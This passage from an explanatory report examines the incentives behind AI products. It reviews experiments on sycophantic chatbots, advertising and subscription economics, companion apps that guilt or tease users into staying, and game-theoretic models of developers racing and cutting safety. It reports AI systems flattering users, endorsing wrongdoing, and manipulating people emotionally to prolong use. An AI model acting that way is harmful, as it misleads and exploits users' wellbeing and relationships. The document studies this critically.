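Two large experiments led to nearly opposite conclusions about how much users want flattery and how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, although readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong.

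Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot.

| Effect of approval compared with disapproval | Imagined disputes | Real quarrels |
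|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. After the real quarrels, they also rated their likelihood of using the approving chatbot again 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Some described it as objective or fair, so they had not recognised the flattery.

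The 13% figure compares the approving chatbot with an unusually harsh one. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) said they told the approving chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather not go back to an adviser who always condemns them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

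The experiments also had no comparison group of people who talked to no one, so the results can't show whether the approving chatbot made people less willing to apologise, the disapproving one made them more willing, or both. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

### Advice about economic choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group without AI. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most for real money. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on what people wanted, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and shares.

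Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. Each participant then made some decisions alone, some after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot that the researchers had set up to resemble ordinary consumer products, and some after talking for about three minutes to a more sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

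The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings. When people decided alone, those who leaned opposite ways ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, about a fifth, and made answers somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct solution. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

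This is probably because the other 38% of the considerations were more useful. Someone who already leans towards giving the stranger nothing has probably thought of the reasons for keeping the money, so they learn more from a reason for sharing it.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and people ended up about as far apart as if they had decided alone. They also rated it slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. About 65% of participants wanted to use the same chatbot again for a later decision. The extra flattery reduced this share by 1.5 percentage points, just short of conventional statistical significance.

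These results partly support the market argument, because people did not reward the worse adviser, but they penalized it only slightly. The extra flattery removed most of the conversation's effect on people's choices, yet the usefulness rating fell by only 2%, and people became more certain that they had chosen well. The share of people who wanted to use the chatbot again was 5.6 percentage points higher when it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, so a company could more than make up for the extra flattery with a moderately better model.

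Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were less sycophantic than later ones, but the researchers found no significant increase since 2024. If users wanted ever more flattery and companies supplied it, sycophancy should have kept rising. But the tests gave the models no information about the user beyond the decision itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant that remembers its user may be more sycophantic than the same model in such a test.

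### Why the two experiments disagree

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps to explain the difference. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabelled AIs and choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI agreed with participants, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned their views.

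| | Cheng and colleagues (real quarrels) | Conlon and Schwardmann | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | 1,510 | 500 |
| Subject | A past quarrel | Mostly economic decisions | A personal situation |
| Alternative to the more sycophantic AI | A disapproving AI | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic AI | A neutral AI and a challenging AI |
| Measure of demand | Stated likelihood of using it again | Choice of chatbot for a later task, which counted for 1% of participants | Choice of AI to continue with |
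| Result for the more sycophantic AI | 13% higher | 1.5 percentage points lower | 54.6% chose it |

Much of the disagreement about demand arises because the studies compared different levels of flattery. Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and people liked it better than a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also close to the commercial average, and people liked it slightly better than a more flattering one. Both results make sense if satisfaction rises with agreement up to roughly the level that companies now supply, then falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found this level. The choices that Ibrahim and colleagues observed also fit, because they removed validating language from their neutral AI's answers in a second step, which made it less agreeable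 than ordinary products.

The subject of the conversation probably matters as well. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, a bad decision cost participants money, so they had a reason to value information. After a quarrel, a person may want comfort more than information. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, so moral content by itself doesn't seem to explain the results. But their moral tasks were about things like sharing money with a stranger, and none required people to admit they had hurt somebody they knew. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery might have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-esteem is at stake.

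The two teams also measured harm differently. Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to an AI with talking to nobody, and for most of their tasks the AI wasn't worse. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to apologise after talking to an approving AI than to a disapproving one. An ordinary chatbot could be better than no advice and still much worse than a good friend. Researchers could make both kinds of comparison by having people discuss a real quarrel with an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one, a neutral one or nobody, and then tracking what they do about it.

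### Three weeks of advice

People may consult an AI about their personal lives many times, and the effects could build up or wear off, so Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. One group had 12 conversations with a sycophantic AI, a second with a neutral one and a third with a challenging one. A fourth had none. The researchers picked topics on which uncritical approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

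By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people with the neutral AI. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

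People in the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with others, and the researchers found no significant effect on how well they felt other people understood them. But their friends seem to have compared less favorably with the AI. In the neutral group, people felt that other humans understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this lead was only 0.13 points, and the narrower it was, the less satisfied people tended to be with their social lives.

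These effects are small, and the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, so other researchers should try to reproduce the result. But the comparison is fairer than one with a hostile chatbot. It also reveals a harm that users would be unlikely to blame on the chatbot, which is that their friends seem a little less understanding than before.

### Whether flattered users stay

Sycophancy affects a company's long-term income only if it changes how many customers stay, and there is little public evidence on whether it does. OpenAI's A/B test measured what users actually did, and they returned more often to the flattering version. However, the test ended before the release, and the two versions differed in more than flattery.

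In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, so flattery doesn't seem to lose its appeal that quickly. About 84% of the people with an AI finished all 12 conversations, and the researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. But participants were paid and would have lost a bonus by leaving, so this may not mean that an AI can challenge people without losing them.

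Some users turn against flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the constant praise irritating, and some stopped trusting the answers. One person who used ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad ideas, and it supported them all. Others gave the same request to Claude or Gemini to see whether a rival would be more critical. Competition can work well for people like these, who can check the advice and switch to a rival. Firms that lose money when an AI approves a bad plan have a similar reason to pay for one that criticizes.

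But Noshin and colleagues also found people who wanted affirmation, often because they were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. Competing companies can serve both groups. By late 2025, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a candid one and a friendly one. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, as Fortune (2026) reported. Most people use whichever model an app offers by default, so that small share doesn't show that everyone else had tired of flattery.

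On this evidence, competition discourages flattery that is blatant enough to embarrass people or gets in the way of their work. It doesn't seem to discourage milder flattery, and may well encourage it when people want to feel better about themselves. Companies could learn more by giving a random group of users a less agreeable version for a year and counting how many kept their subscriptions.

Even that would not fully test whether the AI was good for them. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help if users eventually see through flattery and leave. It would help much less if flattery makes other people seem harder to talk to, because a user who comes to prefer her chatbot to her friends may be very satisfied with it and renew her subscription every year.

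## Revenue that depends on attention

A subscriber who renews every year brings in the same revenue whether she talks to her chatbot for one hour a month or a hundred. Her hours matter much more if advertisers pay for the product or if she buys extras while talking. What competition rewards therefore depends partly on who pays and for what.

Suppose an hour of conversation costs a company 20 cents in computing, and someone uses the product for h hours a month. The prices in this table are invented to show how each source of revenue works.

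| Source of revenue | Monthly profit in dollars | Profit at 20 hours | Effect of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $20 a month | 20 − 0.20h | $16 | Loses 20 cents |
| Fee of 50 cents per hour of use | 0.50h − 0.20h | $6 | Adds 30 cents |
| Advertising worth 30 cents an hour | 0.30h − 0.20h | $2 | Adds 10 cents |
| Companion app at $10 a month, plus 40 cents an hour from adverts and extras | 10 + 0.40h − 0.20h | $14 | Adds 20 cents |

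The fee per use earns the company the most from an extra hour, but the customer sees the bill and has a reason to stop when an hour is no longer worth 50 cents. With advertising, an extra hour costs the user nothing, so the product only has to be slightly more tempting than the alternatives, such as sleep. The company therefore has a reason to pursue engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product so that people use it more often and for longer.

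A subscription company makes the most each month from customers who hardly use the product, which seems to encourage restraint, but those customers also tend to cancel. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, the average one stays for 10 months and brings in $160 in profit, or $16 a month. Suppose a more engaging version raises use from 20 to 30 hours. Monthly profit falls to $14, but if cancellations also fall to 8%, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and brings in $175. The new version raises total profit per subscriber as long as cancellations fall below 8.75%. In the earlier example of the student and her essay, a company with a flat fee offset its rivals' incentive to increase use. Real subscription companies may offset it less, because they also profit when customers form a habit that is hard to give up.

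### How AI products earn money in late 2026

OpenAI uses most of these methods. It sells subscriptions to individuals, products to businesses and access to its models priced by use, and it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 31 August the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). After the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, the yearly rate was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). That rate may not last, because it is calculated from a busy shopping period.

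ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue is less than $3 per user. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. For now, OpenAI gains far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing that user a few more ads, but most users don't pay, and the advertising business is growing quickly.

Advertising revenue also depends on what people talk about. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and advertisers then bid for the ad space. A short conversation about choosing a mattress may therefore earn more than a long one about a divorce. This weakens the incentive to prolong every conversation but gives the company a reason to prefer conversations that lead to a purchase.

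Before the advertisements began, OpenAI promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. It also said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Outsiders can test the first promise to some extent by comparing answers with and without advertisements. The statement about time spent is harder to check, and a company could abide by it while still training its product to bring people back more often. Daily return visits were among the results that made the flattering 2025 version of GPT-4o look successful.

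Anthropic earns its revenue from subscriptions and business customers, and in February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. Meta, by contrast, relies heavily on advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. PPC Land also found that Zuckerberg's August essay on personal agents never uses the word "advertising". The essay does mention an auction in which people could pay for extra computing power.

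Meta can earn advertising money from its assistant without showing ads inside it. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on its other services in most countries. The fully private mode that Zuckerberg has promised would cut off this information, so offering that mode widely could cost Meta money.

PPC Land asks whose goals will prevail when a personal agent that works for a shopper meets an advertising system that works for Meta and its advertisers. More money may be at stake with agents than with chatbots. A 1% commission on a $200 purchase would earn a company $2, as much as it makes from 20 hours of conversation in the advertising example. The company would have a good reason to encourage the purchase, though little reason to waste the shopper's time.

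### Products that people use and wish away

The market argument treats use as evidence of benefit. Two experiments on social media tested this assumption and found different ways it can fail.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. Then they asked how much students would need if all the participating students at their university had also received an offer to stop. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students stop together, themselves included. A computer drew the offers at random, and students knew the researchers might carry out their choices, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

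| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody else keeps the app | $55 | $47 |
| Others have also received an offer to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everybody stopping together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average student who used TikTok wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which each person does better by using the product as long as others use it but would prefer that nobody did. When asked about everyone quitting, about 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users put a negative value on the app. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave as their main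 motive. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps and found no trap, with only 5% of respondents wanting a world without them.

The study has important limits. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to the part of the study that might require them to stop using the app, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% still preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The researchers would also have carried out the joint shutdown only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study gave this about a 45% chance.

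Even someone with perfect self-control can be in such a trap. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) instead studied people who use an app more than they intend to. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed software on their phones to measure their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits, which they usually couldn't override immediately. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they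 were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

The two problems need different remedies. A time limit can help somebody who scrolls for too long, even if nobody else has one. But somebody who stays on Instagram because all her friends are there would be worse off leaving alone, and a rival app can't help much unless her friends move too. Chatbots mostly raise the first problem, because people can talk privately with an AI even if their friends don't use the same product. The second could still arise at work or university, if people feel obliged to use AI because their competitors do.

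### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, noticed that many users say goodbye to the companion before leaving, which gives the app a chance to make them stay. The researchers tested six apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and the researchers read the replies.

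Five of the apps sometimes used guilt, neediness, pressure or a promise of something interesting to try to keep users from leaving. PolyBuzz did so in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. It was also the only one that sold no premium extras at the time.

This fits the idea that revenue shapes behaviour, but six apps can't establish it. Chai, which carried advertisements, used these tactics less often than Replika, which carried no advertisements. The audit also doesn't show whether a company intended the behaviour. A model might have learned clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction, or from training that rewarded longer conversations.

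The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

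| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
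| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Of the 250 participants who replied after a manipulative message, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Some were annoyed, and many replied only to be polite. The hint kept people longest by making them curious, and it didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would quit.

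Competition would probably discourage an app from pretending to grab its user's arm, but it would do little to discourage the hint, which increases use without apparent harm to the company. The effect was only a minute or two among paid participants, and the question about quitting concerned an imaginary app. But a company with millions of users can test many such messages and keep the ones that increase use.

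### Loneliness, time and attachment

Longer conversations would be good if they left people better off. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI tested whether they do in 2025 by asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to different kinds of conversation.

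People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month might have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. The expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, but at equal levels of use the people who heard it were slightly less lonely and less dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that emotional conversations were more common among heavy users and warned that averages across all users could hide effects on a small group.

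In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the AI's warmth more precisely. They found a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and adjusted the model along it to make versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

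In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and their sadness grew faster with the friendlier AI. Those who had used it were also more interested in future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

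Such a person may be an excellent customer for a company that sells subscriptions. The result matters for the market argument because it means that people can become more willing to come back even as they enjoy the AI less. The friendliest version was less popular than a moderately friendly one, so competition does limit warmth, but the moderate version also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the moderate version.

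Newer trials compare chatbots with alternatives. In a two-week study of 296 new university students, those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026) reported that loneliness fell more among participants who gave up AI chatbots for two weeks than among those who kept using them. Those who gave them up also reported more social interactions each day. They were somewhat more satisfied with those interactions, but this difference could have been due to chance.

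That experiment comes closest to testing whether people's own use of AI is good for them. But participants knew whether they had given up their chatbots, and may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see friends. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether the new habits would last. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, but only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to use or avoid the app.

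### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested, some because they preferred the older model for their work and others because they felt they had lost a friend or partner. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to bring it back for paying subscribers. People protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The 0.1% of users who still chose it each day would have been 800,000 people, based on a total of about 800 million.

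The first protest is a clear case of customers making a large AI company reverse a decision. The model they got back was known for flattering people, and attachment to it became a reason to pay for a subscription. Customers may still have had good reasons to want it. Some said it had helped them through illness or isolation, and suddenly withdrawing a product can hurt people who rely on it. The second protest failed, perhaps because the group was small and OpenAI was by then facing lawsuits over harm to users.

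### Companionship, restraint and what customers pay for

Those users could point to evidence that AI companionship has value. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. De Freitas, who exposed the manipulative goodbyes, also led some of that research. Companions may also be less addictive than critics fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

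Heavy use doesn't prove harm either. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems with social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can spend too long on something and still be glad it exists. However, these estimates of benefits usually measure how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. By that measure, TikTok was worth $55 to students who would have paid to be rid of it.

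Subscription companies restrain some heavy users because of the cost. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, after some had kept it running around the clock. Such limits mostly affect people who use AI for long programming jobs. A lonely person who exchanges short messages all evening uses much less computing power, so cost gives the company little reason to encourage that person to stop.

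A company could also sell time limits to its users. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people valued three more weeks of limits at $4.20. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 7.7 hours over three weeks. The company in the advertising example would lose only 77 cents in profit from that reduction, so it could earn more by selling the limits. But phones already include free tools for limiting screen time, and Allcott and colleagues think their limits worked partly because they had guided people through setting them.

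Anthropic has tried to win customers by promising not to show them ads. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, it ran commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots. The bank BNP Paribas estimated that Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT. This is some evidence that promising not to show ads can attract people, though Anthropic had also released a new model a few days earlier, and any Super Bowl commercial brings attention. Advertising did not drive most users away from ChatGPT, which grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than a billion by the following August.

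Anthropic's promise was about advertisements, which users can see for themselves. There is little public evidence that an AI company has gained customers by promising that they will spend less time with its product. A company that gave up the curiosity hook would find that hard to advertise, because the people who stayed an extra minute and a half to hear one more thing mostly didn't think worse of the app for it.

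## When safety competes with speed

Companies that compete for customers' money or attention can release products at different times and still do well. A company that spends an extra six months testing a chatbot loses some sales, but customers can switch to it later if it is better. A delay is much more damaging if the first company to reach a goal wins a prize that latecomers can't share. This creates race dynamics, in which companies face pressure to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may get ahead.

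AI may offer such a prize because AI models help build their successors. Suppose two companies developing the most capable models follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every six months on some measure, the leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's model eight times as capable. This helps explain why Zuckerberg values a lead of only two months so highly.

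Investors add to the pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on expanding AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years. Frontier companies have to earn a profit on their share of this spending, and Mills concludes that they must outpace their competitors to do so.

### Two teams and a dangerous prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

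A team gets 1 point if it builds a working AI and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 points on average, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.008 to the team's expected payoff. But its AI is also slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.003 overall by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

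They stop at 0.5, where a further cut would cost each team as much as it gained. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team averages 0.25 points. Both would have averaged 0.5 if they had kept complete safety. With n teams, the level at which they stop is

s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

Teams that know each other's skill behave differently. Suppose team A has a skill of 0.7 and team B has 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can win with a level just under 0.3, and B prefers a 30% chance of success to letting A win. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. B could then tie only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain, so A wins the race.

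This table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1. The larger μ is, the more skill matters and the less a team can gain by cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Teams | μ = 1 | μ = 3 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody's skill | 5 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 2 | 67% | 15% | 1.3% |
| Only its own skill | 5 | 83% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's skill | 2 | 67% | 30% | 10% |
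| Everybody's skill | 5 | 83% | 54% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, unless teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only unskilled teams cut corners, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Less enmity between teams also reduces the danger. Halving the enmity in the first example removes the risk, but if the two teams know each other's skill, it lowers the risk from 67% to 42%.

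The race is more dangerous when developers know something about their skill than when they know nothing. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers knew almost nothing about it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish their models' scores on standard tests, so each has a fair idea of where it stands. People who make the market argument also want more information, but about safety, so that buyers can choose well. Published capability rankings might mainly help companies judge how many precautions they can take without falling behind.

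The model has no customers. Its teams still want safety, because a disaster leaves them with nothing, yet they take the risk anyway. But the model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that one team wins everything. If customers could later move to a safer AI, coming first would be worth less and teams would have less reason to cut corners.

### People and AI models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. People recruited online played in pairs, each person acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both companies chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half.

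In each round, the two companies scored as if they had split 4 points in proportion to their speed and a safe company had then lost 1 point for its precautions. Two safe companies got 1 point each, and two unsafe ones got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it got 2.4 and its rival got 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had moved furthest won 100 points, or shared them if there was a tie. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. If it had done so in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

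The rules imply these average payoffs for a race of nine rounds:

| Company's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

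A company could therefore take the whole prize from a safe rival by playing a single unsafe round, at little risk. When the maximum risk was high, a company that was always unsafe did badly, but one that stayed safe against such a rival did even worse.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict their behavior in the race, but those choices did not predict it.

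The researchers looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing unsafe development by 1.8 to 1.9.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) in an analysis that ignored players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were no more cautious. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

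*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game and on versions for up to five companies. A model can make a plausible move without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested whether the models knew the rules, could track the race and could calculate payoffs. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or got the payoffs wrong. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or relabeling the two moves, could change what they did later.

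Even models with similar overall rates of unsafe behavior reacted differently to rivals and to their own position. Adding companies had no consistent effect. These results neither confirm nor refute the pattern in people, but they are a reason to be cautious about using AI models to predict how companies will race. A manager who asks an AI whether to match a reckless competitor may also get an answer that depends on how she words the question.

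### How much a prize for speed adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three frontier companies. Each divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable models, and researching safety. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower companies reach each level of capability better prepared.

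A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses together. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds. A company that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together has a 55% chance of winning the prize. By the same formula, a company that finishes five months after them has about a 26% chance.

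The companies hurry partly to win the prize and partly because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The table shows the effect of removing one or both incentives from the model.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
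| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the three companies together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

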